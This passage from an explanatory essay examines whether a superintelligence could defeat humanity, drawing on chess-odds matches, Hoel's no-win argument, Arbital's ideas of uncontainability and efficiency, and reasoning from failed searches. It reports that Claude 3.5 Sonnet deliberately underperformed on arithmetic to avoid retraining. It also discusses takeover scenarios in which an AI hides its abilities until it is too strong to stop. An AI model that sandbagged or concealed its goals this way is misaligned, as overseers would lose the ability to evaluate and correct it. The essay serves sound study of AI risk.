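points per game, with half a point for a draw. titotal's rating was about 1,100 and Stockfish's about 3,550, so in an even game titotal's expected score was less than one in a million. But when Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. When it started without a rook, titotal needed about 50 games to win one.

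titotal won by exchanging pieces whenever possible. On the usual scale, a queen is worth nine points, a rook five, a bishop or knight three and a pawn one. A player with an extra queen starts with 39 points against 30, which is 30 per cent more. Once both sides have exchanged all their bishops and knights, the score is 27 to 18, or 50 per cent more, and the stronger player has fewer pieces left with which to set traps.

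Later readers pointed out that Stockfish was a poor choice for this test. It assumes that its opponent will reply perfectly, so when it is losing it does little to confuse a weaker player. Several people have since adapted Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's methods, for odds games, independently of the program's main project. Their versions avoid exchanges and keep the position as complicated as they can.

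Versions of the chess engine Leela that play with a material handicap have done better than many people expected. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* estimated that losing its queen would cut AlphaZero's effective rating from about 3,500 to 1,500, and inferred that a grandmaster rated 2,500 should reliably crush it. Under the Elo formula, the grandmaster would score 99.7 per cent. But by December 2025, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), a person had to be rated about 2,400, nearly an international master, just to break even in blitz (games of a few minutes) against Leela without its queen. The grandmaster would score only 64 per cent against an opponent of that strength.

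Leela has also played grandmasters with smaller handicaps.

| Date | Grandmaster | Leela gave up | Grandmaster's time | Score, grandmaster first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | Knight | Rapid and blitz | 7–3 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | Knight | Rapid and blitz | 4.5–9.5 |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 4.5–3.5 |
| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 2–14 |
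| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 4.5–9.5 |
| Early 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen, in return for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 20–14 |

Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) attributes the difference between their results to a new neural network that the developers had trained specifically for odds games. Navara had prepared carefully, and the grandmaster Matthew Sadler reports that Navara's rules for himself included exchanging queens and keeping positions simple, much the same approach as titotal's.

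Larry Kaufman reported in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025) that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest players in the world, won his first game against Leela at knight odds and then lost 13 of the next 15. Kaufman is a grandmaster who runs the bots on his home computers, so he isn't a neutral observer. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), he writes that Nakamura expected the loss of a rook to hamper Leela more than it did. Nakamura had also drawn a match at queen odds in bullet chess, which is faster than blitz.

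People do much better with more time. Benjamin was 60 and rated 2,473, far below Nakamura, but he won his match at the slow time control, according to VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*. Leela moved almost instantly and examined only 20,000 positions per move, so it wasn't at full strength. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* explains that extra time helps the weaker player more in odds games. This is presumably because the weaker player already has a winning position and only needs to avoid mistakes.

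The tournament in Jerusalem tested this at rook odds, with 90 minutes per player plus 30 seconds a move. Leela played 17 people with an average rating of 2,166, none of them grandmasters. It won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, which corresponds to a rating of about 2,320. In blitz against grandmasters from the world's top 50, its results at the same odds had corresponded to about 2,910. Everyone who won a game against Leela in Jerusalem played it with an accuracy of at least 97 per cent, as measured by Stockfish, and some people lost with 90 to 92 per cent.

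Xiong's win shows that people can adapt too. Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games, with Leela giving up its queen for a knight. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), none of the other grandmasters and international masters who tried broke even. Xiong had a losing record on his first day. He said he had benefited from his many earlier games against the version without a queen.

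The chess engine Leela can start without a knight and still beat people, although it would lose every such game to a perfect player. It wins because people make mistakes. It can cause more of them by keeping the position complicated while the clock runs, so its chances are quite good against a person who is short of time.

Real conflict differs from chess in ways that could help either side. titotal notes that real conflict involves secrets, new technology and people who change sides, all of which should favour the more intelligent party. But people's advantage in resources could be far larger than an extra queen, especially if they discover a hostile AI early, while it still depends on them for electricity and computers. Unlike chess players, people might also not realise that a conflict had started.

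Another difference is that the bots could practise the whole game. By December 2025 they had played more than a million games against people, and the developers had repeatedly used the results to improve them. A superintelligence could practise parts of a conflict, such as persuading people or breaking into computers, but it couldn't practise the whole conflict against humanity a million times, and it might have to win on its first attempt.

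### Positions that intelligence cannot win

*Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, an essay by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel in The Intrinsic Perspective, assumes for the sake of argument that somebody builds an AI a hundred times smarter than people at everything they do. Hoel says he still wouldn't worry. He says he could beat the AI at chess if it had only a king and pawns, though he isn't a practised player. He also thinks a 30-second head start would probably be enough for the best human players to win consistently at StarCraft, a strategy game in which players gather resources and build armies in real time.

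Hoel then imagines a game called Conquer the World, in which a lone agent has to defeat every nation without dying. He compares it to a game of StarCraft where the AI starts with a single worker and its opponents' bases already fill the map. He thinks that no strategy can consistently win Conquer the World and that a smart enough AI would know this.

Hoel is clearly right that some positions are unwinnable. Anyone who says that a sufficiently intelligent agent will always find a way has to explain how it would beat a competent player at chess with only a king and pawns. Hoel's examples also show why people overestimate intelligence. We usually see it tested in contests where everything else is equal, so we rarely see how much other factors matter.

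Identifying the unwinnable positions in advance is much harder. The estimate for AlphaZero without its queen was about 900 points too low, even though chess has simple rules and good statistics. The size of a handicap can even depend on which knight is missing. According to an assessment in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), Leela broke even without its king's knight but struggled without its queen's knight. Nobody has comparable statistics for an AI against the world, so Hoel can't measure how bad the AI's position would be.

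Hoel also asks how an AI could conquer the world if it couldn't even predict next week's weather. One of his readers answers that the AI wouldn't need a forecast if its plan worked in any weather. As with pinball, an agent can control some things it can't predict.

The best reply to Hoel is that the AI may not have to start with a single worker. Alexander the Great, whom a reader mentions as a would-be conqueror of the world, inherited a kingdom and an army. A company that builds a superintelligence would probably give it computers, money and customers, because it would be of little use without them. Another reader thinks people are more likely to hand over control voluntarily. If an AI makes better decisions than they do, they may let it decide more and more, until they need it as much as they need electricity. If it then turned out to have goals of its own, people would be the ones in the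 unwinnable position.

This reply accepts Hoel's main point, since the AI would win through its strong position as well as its intelligence. It also makes the outcome depend on what people do, because they would have years to watch how the system behaves and decide how much to let it control, although a system that planned ahead might behave well until it no longer needed to. Hoel's argument is therefore good against the story of a new AI that escapes from a sealed computer and takes over within days, but it would be much less reassuring about the same AI ten years later if it were running the power stations.

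## Arguments from strategies we cannot foresee

Someone who proposes a plan for a superintelligence, such as Yudkowsky's molecular factory, has to defend every step. Many people think they don't need to propose one, because a much smarter agent would find a plan that nobody else could imagine. They point out that a beginner playing a chess champion can be sure of losing without being able to say how.

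### Predicting the winner but not the moves

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge wanted to write about the first person with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell turned him down: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses chess to explain the difficulty. (Arbital was a reference site, and Yudkowsky wrote much of its material on AI.) Anyone who could always predict the moves of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they couldn't predict its moves. But they knew that it chose moves to win, and they could confidently predict that it would beat them. Vingean uncertainty means being unable to predict a smarter agent's actions while still being able to predict that it will reach its goal.

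This can seem inconsistent, because the moves determine the result. Arbital illustrates the puzzle with an imaginary player, RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, a novice gives every legal move a probability, and RandomBlue picks its own move at random using those probabilities. If the novice has no idea what Deep Blue will play and gives each of 20 legal moves a 5 per cent chance, RandomBlue is equally likely to play any of them. The novice predicts the same probabilities for both players' next moves, yet should expect to lose to Deep Blue and could well beat RandomBlue.

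We can sometimes predict that someone will succeed without being able to predict what they will do. Suppose a quiz has twenty questions, each asking whether a particular digit of π, somewhere beyond the millionth, is odd or even. One contestant has a computer that can calculate the digits, and the other flips a coin. An onlooker has only a 50% chance of predicting any answer from either contestant. But the onlooker can be nearly certain that the first contestant will get all twenty right, while the second has about one chance in a million. This is because the first contestant's answers depend on the digits, which the onlooker doesn't know, whereas the coin flips are unrelated to them.

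Chess is similar, because the rules determine which moves are good but nobody can work out all the consequences. How the novice should react to a surprising move depends on the opponent. If Deep Blue makes a move that seemed very unlikely, the move is probably stronger than the novice realized, so the novice should expect to lose sooner, whereas the same move from RandomBlue should lead the novice to expect to win sooner.

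The novice needs a reason to expect Deep Blue to win other than being unable to predict its moves. Deep Blue would have beaten its own programmers in both 1996 and 1997. In February 1996 they couldn't predict its moves either, but it lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by four points to two. An improved version beat him narrowly in May 1997.

The onlooker must also know what the agent is trying to do, which is easy in chess but might not be with a superintelligence. Arbital argues that some means are useful for many ends. If we found a huge alien machine full of superconducting cables, we could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently, even if we didn't know what the electricity was for.

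### Strategies we could not recognise

An agent is cognitively uncontainable if people can't survey all the strategies open to it, so it may do something nobody considered. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives superior intelligence as the classic cause but allows for others. A less capable system can also surprise people if it searches where they find it hard to look.

In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an experiment in which a program evolved electronic circuits by varying them at random and keeping the best. They wanted a circuit that would generate a regular oscillation, but one of the circuits worked as a radio instead, picking up a signal from a nearby computer and amplifying it. The program was far less intelligent than an electrical engineer, so a surprising strategy is only weak evidence of great intelligence.

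Uncontainability is strong when the agent knows facts that people don't, and can use them in strategies that people wouldn't recognise as successful even if they saw them in advance. Arbital's example is someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They might well understand a plan to run cold river water over the walls. But they wouldn't see from a drawing of an air conditioner that it would cool the house. An air conditioner compresses a fluid, lets it shed heat outdoors and then lets it expand, and they wouldn't know that expansion makes the fluid cold.

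The air conditioner example is good evidence that a more knowledgeable agent can do things that others can't foresee. It is weaker evidence that a more intelligent agent can, because people today aren't obviously cleverer than people were in the eleventh century. They have air conditioners because of centuries of experiments and better tools. A superintelligence might get some of the same advantage by combining facts that people have already published, but it would have to get the rest by experiment.

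We can also ask how well someone in the eleventh century could have predicted particular achievements. They would have been wrong to set a low limit on what people could do a thousand years later. But they might instead have reasoned that people so far ahead would find a way to do whatever they wanted.

| Goal that someone in the eleventh century might have named | Can people do it in 2026? |
|---|---|
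| Cool a house in midsummer | Yes, easily |
| Talk to a relative in a distant country | Yes, easily |
| Cure leprosy | Yes, with several months of antibiotics |
| Turn lead into gold | Only in minute traces, at enormous cost |
| Live for 500 years | No |
| Build a wheel that turns for ever and grinds corn | No, and physics rules it out |

People have badly wanted all six of these things. Someone with eleventh-century knowledge couldn't have known that leprosy would become curable and that old age would not, at least so far.

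### Rich domains

People are most likely to miss strategies in a rich domain. *Rich domain*, a short note, gives two conditions for one. The search space must be too large and irregular for us to find all the best strategies, and our knowledge of how the domain works must not let us easily rule out an event or show that a goal is out of reach. The note orders some examples from poor to rich: pure noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), pure chess, pure Go, real noughts and crosses, the human brain, the internet and the whole real world. Real noughts and crosses is richer than pure Go because a player can distract a real opponent.

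According to the "real is rich" thesis, almost all real-world problems are rich, or might be for all we know, because most things in the world are entangled with so many others. In a real game of chess, for example, a player could annoy or drug the opponent, bribe the referee, or switch the pieces while nobody is looking. To make the claim less vague, the thesis adds that we should give any superintelligence at least a one-in-three probability of being uncontainable, unless its options are no more complicated than those of a machine that only reports whether mathematical statements are provable from the standard axioms. This probability concerns whether we can survey the superintelligence's strategies, not whether it would reach any particular goal.

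The thesis fails for noughts and crosses as a pure game. It has fewer than 6,000 possible positions, many children play it perfectly, and a superintelligence could do no better than draw against them. Arbital accepts this, but points out that every game takes place in the real world, where a program might offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human player in the face. The program could do this if it had the money and a way to contact the bystander. So the richness of a domain depends partly on what the agent can affect.

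Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* defines rich problems more narrowly, counting a problem as rich only if more computing power would keep improving on the best solution so far. The article contrasts this with a problem whose only good solution is like a peak in the middle of a flat plain, too hard for any feasible search to find, and concedes that an advanced agent might do no better than a person on such a problem.

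A problem can be rich under the first definition but not the second. Breaking an AES key is rich under the first because the cipher may have a weakness that nobody has found. If it has none, the problem isn't rich under the second. Only richness in the second sense is a reason to expect success, because the first definition describes our ignorance.

### Efficiency without perfection

People who appeal to unforeseen strategies often assume a superintelligence would be efficient. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as efficient, relative to us in some domain, if we can never systematically predict a real error it will make.

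We can't predict which way a superintelligence's estimates will be wrong. It may not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but we shouldn't be able to predict that it will guess 10 per cent too high, because it could use the same reasoning to correct its guess. Arbital compares this to the share prices of large companies, which are sometimes badly wrong, although hardly anyone can reliably predict a 10 per cent change over the next month.

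For actions, efficiency means that the agent's strategy serves its goals at least as well as the best strategy we can think of. This is a good answer to some predictions of failure. Suppose a sceptic expects a superintelligence that wants money to rob a bank and get caught. If the sceptic can see that an online business would earn more with less risk, so could an efficient agent, and it wouldn't rob the bank.

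An efficient agent is one whose play we can't improve, but its play can still be far from optimal. A beginner can't improve on the moves of a strong club player, who still makes plenty of mistakes. Even optimal play can't win from a hopeless position, such as Hoel's king and pawns against a full set of pieces. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* suggests picturing an efficient agent as a time machine that always produces whichever output leads to the most paperclips, but it also warns that this picture is a poor guide to how much the agent can do.

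Efficiency does set a minimum on what the agent would achieve, because if people know a plan that would work with its resources, an efficient agent would do at least as well. But anyone who argues this way has to describe and defend the plan, as titotal's opponents had to with nanotechnology.

Efficiency is also a strong assumption. Arbital argues that corporations aren't efficient, since a company's share price often rises as soon as the company ends a mistake that investors had noticed for years. One commenter objected that few arguments about superintelligence need the assumption, because an AI that was smarter than people in only some ways could cause most of the same problems. The reply conceded that efficiency is "often overpowered as an assumption for the conclusion being offered".

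### Easy and hard predictions

Yudkowsky and Soares begin *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by distinguishing easy predictions about the future from hard ones. Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* cites their example of a lottery ticket, whose winning numbers are hard to predict, though it's easy to predict that the ticket won't win. They also think it's relatively easy to notice that the laws of physics allow something and predict that somebody will eventually do it, but much harder to predict when. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the easy prediction that matters most to them is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it.

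The book's website supports this with an example from chess. In answer to the question *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they couldn't predict the moves of the program Stockfish 17 but could easily predict that it would beat them. They expect the same of AIs that act in the real world. They argue that the smarter an AI is, the harder it is to predict what it will do, and the easier it is to predict that it will achieve its goals.

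The lottery and chess predictions are easy because we know a lot about both games. A lottery that draws six numbers from 49 has 13,983,816 possible results, and Stockfish has a very long record of beating people. The prediction that people will eventually do whatever physics allows is close to Bostrom's completion conjecture, which allows exceptions and gives no date. So we can easily predict the contest between people and a superintelligence only if we know something comparable about it.

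There is no record of contests between people and a superintelligence, so Yudkowsky and Soares need other reasons to think that the AI would win. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of their book for Lawfare, summarises their reasons. Computer circuits switch far faster than neurons fire, so an AI could think much faster than a person. It could also copy itself in minutes, remember more and use science that people haven't discovered. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the contest to one between a cavalry regiment from 1825 and a modern army.

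Cavalry officers in 1825 could not have foreseen a drone strike, but the modern army in the comparison arrives with its aircraft, fuel and ammunition. A modern general who arrived in 1825 with knowledge of drones but no equipment would still lose to a cavalry regiment. The comparison therefore assumes that the superintelligence has already turned its knowledge into weapons, and sceptics' main doubt is whether it could do this before people stopped it.

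Yudkowsky and Soares also rely on there being many routes. In the book's story, an AI called Sable tries various tactics, and it doesn't matter much which of them works. If ten tactics each had an independent 20 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89 per cent.

But the tactics may share a requirement. Suppose they all fail if people notice within the first month, and there is an even chance that people will. Then the chance of success can't exceed 50 per cent, however many tactics the AI has. Tactics we haven't imagined raise this limit only if they can succeed after people have noticed.

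### Two conclusions

If we can't foresee an agent's strategies, we usually can't set a low upper bound on what it could achieve. Arbital draws this conclusion, rather cautiously, from strong uncontainability. People often draw the much stronger conclusion that the agent could achieve some particular outcome, such as curing a disease or defeating every army. If K stands for "we know that", ¬ for "not" and ∃s for "there is a strategy s such that", the two claims are

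¬K ¬∃s (s reaches the goal)

∃s (s reaches the goal).

The first claim is that we haven't ruled out a strategy, and the second is that one exists. Even the second doesn't establish capability, because the agent still has to find the strategy and carry it out.

Being unable to rule out that a superintelligence could do something doesn't show that it could. For example, a superintelligence might be able to build a safe that nothing could ever open, by some method we can't imagine, and a superintelligence might also be able to find a way to open any safe. We may be unable to rule out either claim, but they can't both be true. Anyone who accepts "it would find a way" as enough support for one has to accept it for the other.

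We can conclude that the agent could reach a particular goal only if we have a record of success or a reason to think the goal is reachable. A novice facing a chess champion has both, because the champion has beaten hundreds of similar players from the same starting position, and people often win from that position. But if the champion had only a king left, the novice would be right to expect at least a draw, since a king alone can't give checkmate.

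The goal also has to be general enough. The novice can predict that the champion will win, but not that the champion will win on move 23 by turning a pawn into a knight. Similarly, a good reason to think a superintelligence would greatly improve medicine would be a weaker reason to think it would cure Alzheimer's disease.

In some fields we can set an upper bound on what a superintelligence could do without foreseeing its strategies. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that the physics of energy production is so constrained and well understood that a superintelligence would build only things people had at least considered, such as fusion or superconducting power lines. But a Victorian physicist might have argued much the same and been wrong. In 1862 Lord Kelvin calculated that the Sun had probably shone for less than 100 million years, because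 he knew of no better source for its heat than its own contraction. His limit was too low by a factor of more than 40 because the Sun runs on nuclear fusion.

Today's physics does set an upper bound, though a high one. Fusing hydrogen into helium converts about 0.7 per cent of the fuel's mass into energy. Converting all of the mass would yield about 140 times as much energy per kilogram. If that physics is right, no fuel can yield more, even in a reactor designed by a superintelligence.

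### The comparison with sceptical theism

In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), Danaher compares one part of the case for AI risk with an argument about God. Some suffering seems to serve no purpose, such as that of a deer burning unseen in a forest fire. Many atheists infer that it probably has no purpose, and therefore that a perfectly good and all-powerful God probably doesn't exist. Sceptical theists reply that people know too little to make this inference, since God might have reasons humans can't understand.

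Danaher criticises a passage about testing in Bostrom's 2014 book. People may conclude that an AI is safe if it behaves well in repeated tests. Bostrom replies that an AI with hostile goals might behave well until it was too strong for anyone to stop, and might also hide how capable it was. Like the sceptical theist, Bostrom challenges a natural inference from how things seem by appealing to a mind that could see much further than ours.

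Critics of sceptical theism say that it would leave people unable to act. Someone who believed it and found a dying child tied to a tree couldn't know whether to help, since the child's suffering might serve an unseen good. Danaher thinks Bostrom's reply could have similar effects. By Bostrom's reasoning, IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson was, for all we know, already hiding its true intelligence. Danaher suggests that this is absurd, and that people who argue about AI risk let mere possibilities count for far too much. He also sets out the opposite view, without choosing between the two. If Bostrom is right to take such possibilities seriously, perhaps we should be far more worried than Bostrom is, and shut down AI research altogether.

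The worry about hidden abilities seems less absurd now than it did in 2015. In December 2024 the testing organisation Apollo Research reported that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes deliberately gave wrong answers to arithmetic questions after reading that a high score would lead its developers to remove its knowledge of arithmetic. This is no reason to suspect Watson, but it shows that researchers can look for concealment and sometimes find it, so they needn't dismiss the possibility or assume the worst.

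Danaher's comparison with sceptical theism concerns whether an AI would turn on people, but it also applies to what an AI could do. A sceptic sees no way for a superintelligence to overpower people and infers that there probably is no way. The reply that there may be ways the sceptic can't see blocks this inference, just as the sceptical theist's reply blocks the inference that the deer's suffering probably served no purpose. But the sceptical theist hasn't shown that the suffering did serve a purpose, and believes that it did only because of a prior belief in a good God. Someone who appeals to unseen strategies likewise needs a separate reason to believe that there are any.

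Danaher notes that God, unlike a superintelligence, is supposed to be maximally powerful. A believer can therefore be sure that God has the means to do anything possible. People who say that a superintelligence would always find a way treat it as if it were maximally powerful too. They also tend to forget that there may be obstacles nobody can foresee, like the microscope tips that kept losing their shape on diamond.

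### Whether anyone can test the claim

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work with AI. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes no testable predictions about the systems that come before superintelligence. They call the theory "functionally unfalsifiable" and say the method of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is closer to theology than to science.

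They mainly attack its claims about what AIs want. In their example, a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence. They think the same of the suggestion that today's friendly AIs are secretly hostile.

The charge also applies to the claim that some unforeseen strategy would work. No list of failed strategies can refute that claim, because the next strategy might succeed. A single success would prove it and refute the opposite claim, that no strategy would work, which is hard to prove because only a general argument could establish it.

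Some defenders of the pessimistic view reply that a theory is testable only relative to a rival. Suppose three people are watching a fire spread towards a dog. One predicts that the fire will go out, another that it will grow and kill the dog, and the third that it will grow but the dog will somehow survive. If the fire grows, the first prediction is refuted, but nobody can tell which of the other two is right until the end. Similarly, the defenders argue, a prediction of superintelligence without disaster is just as hard to test as their own. Critics answer that a theory which fits every possible observation is a bad one, whatever its rivals are. The defenders are right that an untestable claim may be true and that their opponents have the same difficulty, but this is a reason for both sides to be less confident.

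The claim about strategies would be easier to test if, before each new AI system appeared, experts listed a hundred goals they saw no way for it to reach, and later counted how many it had reached. The Erdős benchmark already does something similar for mathematics, and a quarter of its open problems were solved within three months, many of them by AI. That is an impressive record of finding what experts couldn't foresee, but nobody has one like it for curing diseases or winning wars, where attempts are slow and failure has serious consequences.

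Barnett and colleagues expect AIs to pass through many intermediate levels of power, which would give people time to collect such evidence. They compare AIs at these levels to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. Arbital would presumably answer that corporations aren't efficient, so we can learn little from Microsoft's limits about an agent that is. That's reasonable, but it leaves open how much more an efficient agent could do with Microsoft's resources.

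### Obstacles that stop many plans at once

Kraus thinks the book leaves open how hard it is to align a superintelligence, whether a misaligned one would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds one. On the second question, he objects that intelligence isn't the same as power, and that it is far from guaranteed that Sable would get past one obstacle after another. He treats the story as a list of opportunities to stop an AI. Better security at AI companies and biology laboratories would block some of Sable's steps, and cheap language models could read an AI's messages and memory for signs of hostility. He also doubts that even a superhuman AI would find it easy to invent self-replicating factories.

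Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that blocking Sable's steps stops only Sable's plan, and that a real superintelligence would use one we haven't thought of. This reply works well against narrow defences, such as better locks on biology laboratories, but less well against a defence that limits something most plans need. For example, a bank that caps withdrawals at £500 a day limits the losses from every way of stealing a card, including ways nobody has invented yet, as long as the thief can't change the cap. In a rich domain we can't be completely sure that a superintelligence couldn't change such a limit, though we can often make changing it much harder.

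Kraus adds that by the time a superintelligence exists, there could be billions of other capable AI agents to oppose it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people wouldn't know how to keep those agents on their side, and that the agents might work with one another instead. Kraus thinks alignment might be easier than they expect. He argues that it's "hard to rule out" that near-future AIs will be capable enough to help solve alignment and safe enough to use. But this argument also relies on what nobody can rule out, though its conclusion is hopeful. To make it convincing, he would need evidence that AI systems are already doing useful alignment research, or a specific reason to expect that they will.

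## What a failure to find something shows

If a superintelligence would find any strategy that exists, its failure to find one would be a good reason to think none exists. People already reason this way about less capable searchers. They argue that a theorem has no short proof because mathematicians would have found one, or that a program is secure because experts have checked it for years. The strength of these arguments depends mainly on how likely the searchers were to find the thing if it existed.

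Suppose that 100 of 200 old houses have a forgotten letter in the attic. A careful searcher who finds 90 per cent of the letters will miss 10, and so will find nothing in 110 houses. Of those 110 houses, 10 have a letter, or about 9 per cent. A careless searcher who finds only 30 per cent of the letters will find nothing in 170 houses, and 70 of them, or 41 per cent, have a letter.

In general, let p be the probability, before the search, that the thing exists, and let r be the probability that the search finds it if it does. The search fails if the thing exists and the searcher misses it, which has probability p(1 − r), or if the thing doesn't exist, which has probability 1 − p. These add up to 1 − pr, so after a failed search the probability that the thing exists is

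p(1 − r) / (1 − pr).

| Chance of finding the thing if it exists (r) | Probability that it exists after a failed search, if p was 50% | If p was 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 86% |
| 90% | 9% | 47% |
| 99% | 1% | 8% |

The inference from possibility to capability assumes that r is close to 1 for a superintelligence. If so, a superintelligence's failure to do something would be nearly conclusive evidence that it can't be done. Similarly, someone who takes a failure by one of today's models as proof that a thing can't be done is assuming that the model would almost certainly have done it if it were possible. This is an odd assumption for an AI sceptic to make. The Erdős problems are also evidence against it, since several that no model solved in the benchmark run were solved soon afterwards.

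A very intelligent searcher can still have a low r, the chance of finding something if it exists. Suppose there is an even chance that the bare safe is welded shut, so that no combination opens it. If a superintelligence tries three combinations and fails, the chance that some combination works is still almost exactly 50 per cent, because r was only three in a million. A superintelligence that looked for a cure for Alzheimer's disease but could not run experiments might also have a low r, and its failure would then be weak evidence that there is no cure.

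People can also overestimate r because they don't know that something has gone wrong with the search. After an Air France airliner crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, ships listened for the beacons on its flight recorders for about a month and heard nothing, so the wreck seemed unlikely to be near the plane's last known position. In 2011 analysts calculated that if both beacons had failed, the wreck was probably close to that position. Searchers found it there after about a week.

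### Tourists from the future

In 1992 the physicist Stephen Hawking argued in *Chronology protection conjecture* that the laws of physics prevent anyone from building a time machine. His main reason was a calculation that if somebody bent space and time almost enough to allow travel into the past, quantum effects would produce an enormous density of energy, which would probably stop the time machine from forming. He ended the paper with what he called strong experimental evidence, that "we have not been invaded by hordes of tourists from the future".

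This is an argument from a failed search, where r is the chance that we would have noticed visitors if time travel were possible. Hawking (1999), in his lecture *Space and Time Warps*, gives a reason to think r is high. He finds it hard to believe that nobody from the future would show off, even if they had good reasons to keep time travel secret from us.

He then offers an explanation for the missing tourists that makes r zero. People might be able to bend space and time enough for time travel only in the future, and then nobody could travel back to the present. Similarly, in the 1992 paper's example of a time machine, travellers can't go back to before the region of space and time that the machine has bent. So the absence of tourists is no evidence against the kind of machine the paper is about, and the case against it depends on the calculation.

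The absence of tourists from the future does count against a universe in which people could always have travelled to any date. In the 1940s the mathematician Kurt Gödel found that Einstein's equations allow a universe in which people could travel into the past. But physicists already had a better reason to think we don't live in Gödel's universe, since it doesn't expand and ours does.

Hawking later tested for time travellers by holding a party for them on 28 June 2009. He announced it only afterwards, so that only someone from the future could know about it in time, and no one came. *Where Are All The Tourists From 3025?* (Jackson, 2025) describes the party and proposes another reason why we might see no visitors even if time machines are possible. In Jackson's model, travellers keep changing history, and each change raises or lowers the number of time machines ever built by one. The number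 eventually reaches zero, just as a gambler who bets a pound at a time, and whose winnings can't exceed some limit, eventually goes broke. No travellers are then left to change history again, so it settles on a version without time machines. Nobody knows whether history can change at all, so this explanation is speculative, but it shows another way that r could be zero.

Nemiroff and Wilson (2013), in *Searching the Internet for evidence of time travelers*, looked for tweets and search queries that mentioned things before anyone could have known about them, such as a tweet naming a new pope before his election. They also asked for emails or tweets sent before their request. They found no time travellers, and they accept that this doesn't disprove time travel. Suppose that, if time travel is possible, there is a 10 per cent chance that someone has visited our time, a 10 per cent chance that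 such a visitor left a trace online, and a 50 per cent chance that the search would catch it. Then r is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or half a per cent, and finding nothing lowers the probability that time travel is possible from, say, 50 per cent to 49.9. Even a perfect search would have raised r only to 1 per cent.

### The banknote on the pavement

In an old joke, an economist tells a friend not to pick up a banknote from the pavement, because if it were real, someone would have taken it already. On a busy street, almost anyone who sees a banknote will pick it up, so people who go looking for one will usually find none. But this is a poor reason to ignore a banknote you can see, since it takes only a moment to check.

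The argument is much weaker when searching is expensive. Suppose a £20 note may be lying in a field, and searching the field would take an hour that people value at £15. Nobody who cares only about the money will search unless they think the chance of finding it is above 75 per cent. The note could therefore lie there for years, even if everyone who passes thinks it is probably there. If a machine could search the field for 15 pence, a search would be worthwhile whenever the chance was above 0.75 per cent.

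In 1980 the economists Grossman and Stiglitz showed in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* that the same is true of financial markets. In their model, the return on a risky asset is θ + ε. A trader can pay c to learn θ, but nobody can know ε in advance. Traders who learn that θ is high buy the asset, which pushes up its price. The others can then learn something about θ from the price for free, although random changes in the asset's supply make the price harder to interpret.

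If the price revealed θ completely, nobody would gain anything by paying for the information. But if nobody paid, the price couldn't reveal θ at all, and it would be worth somebody's while to pay (unless the cost was too high). The market settles between these extremes, at the point where the advantage of being informed is just worth its cost. When some traders pay and others don't, the share of the variation in θ that the price fails to reveal is

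(e^(2ac) − 1) / n,

where a measures how much traders dislike risk and n is the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε. If n is 1 and a × c is 0.05, the price misses about 10.5 per cent of the variation. If the cost falls to a tenth of that, the price misses about 1 per cent. Some opportunities therefore remain as long as the information costs anything.

People's failure to take an opportunity is only weak evidence that a superintelligence couldn't find one. It might search with much less effort than they do, so many opportunities that weren't worth an expert's time could be worth its own. But if earlier AI systems have already made searching easy, they will have taken many of these opportunities before a superintelligence arrives.

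### Flaws in old software

Programmers have their own version of the banknote argument. In the 1990s Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that if enough people can read a program's code, somebody will notice each mistake. This was a common reason to trust open-source software, whose code anyone can read.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in the spring of that year its model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious security flaws that developers hadn't known about. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, and automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it. Anthropic sells access to its models, so it has an interest in making them look capable, but it says the maintainers of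 both programs have since fixed these flaws.

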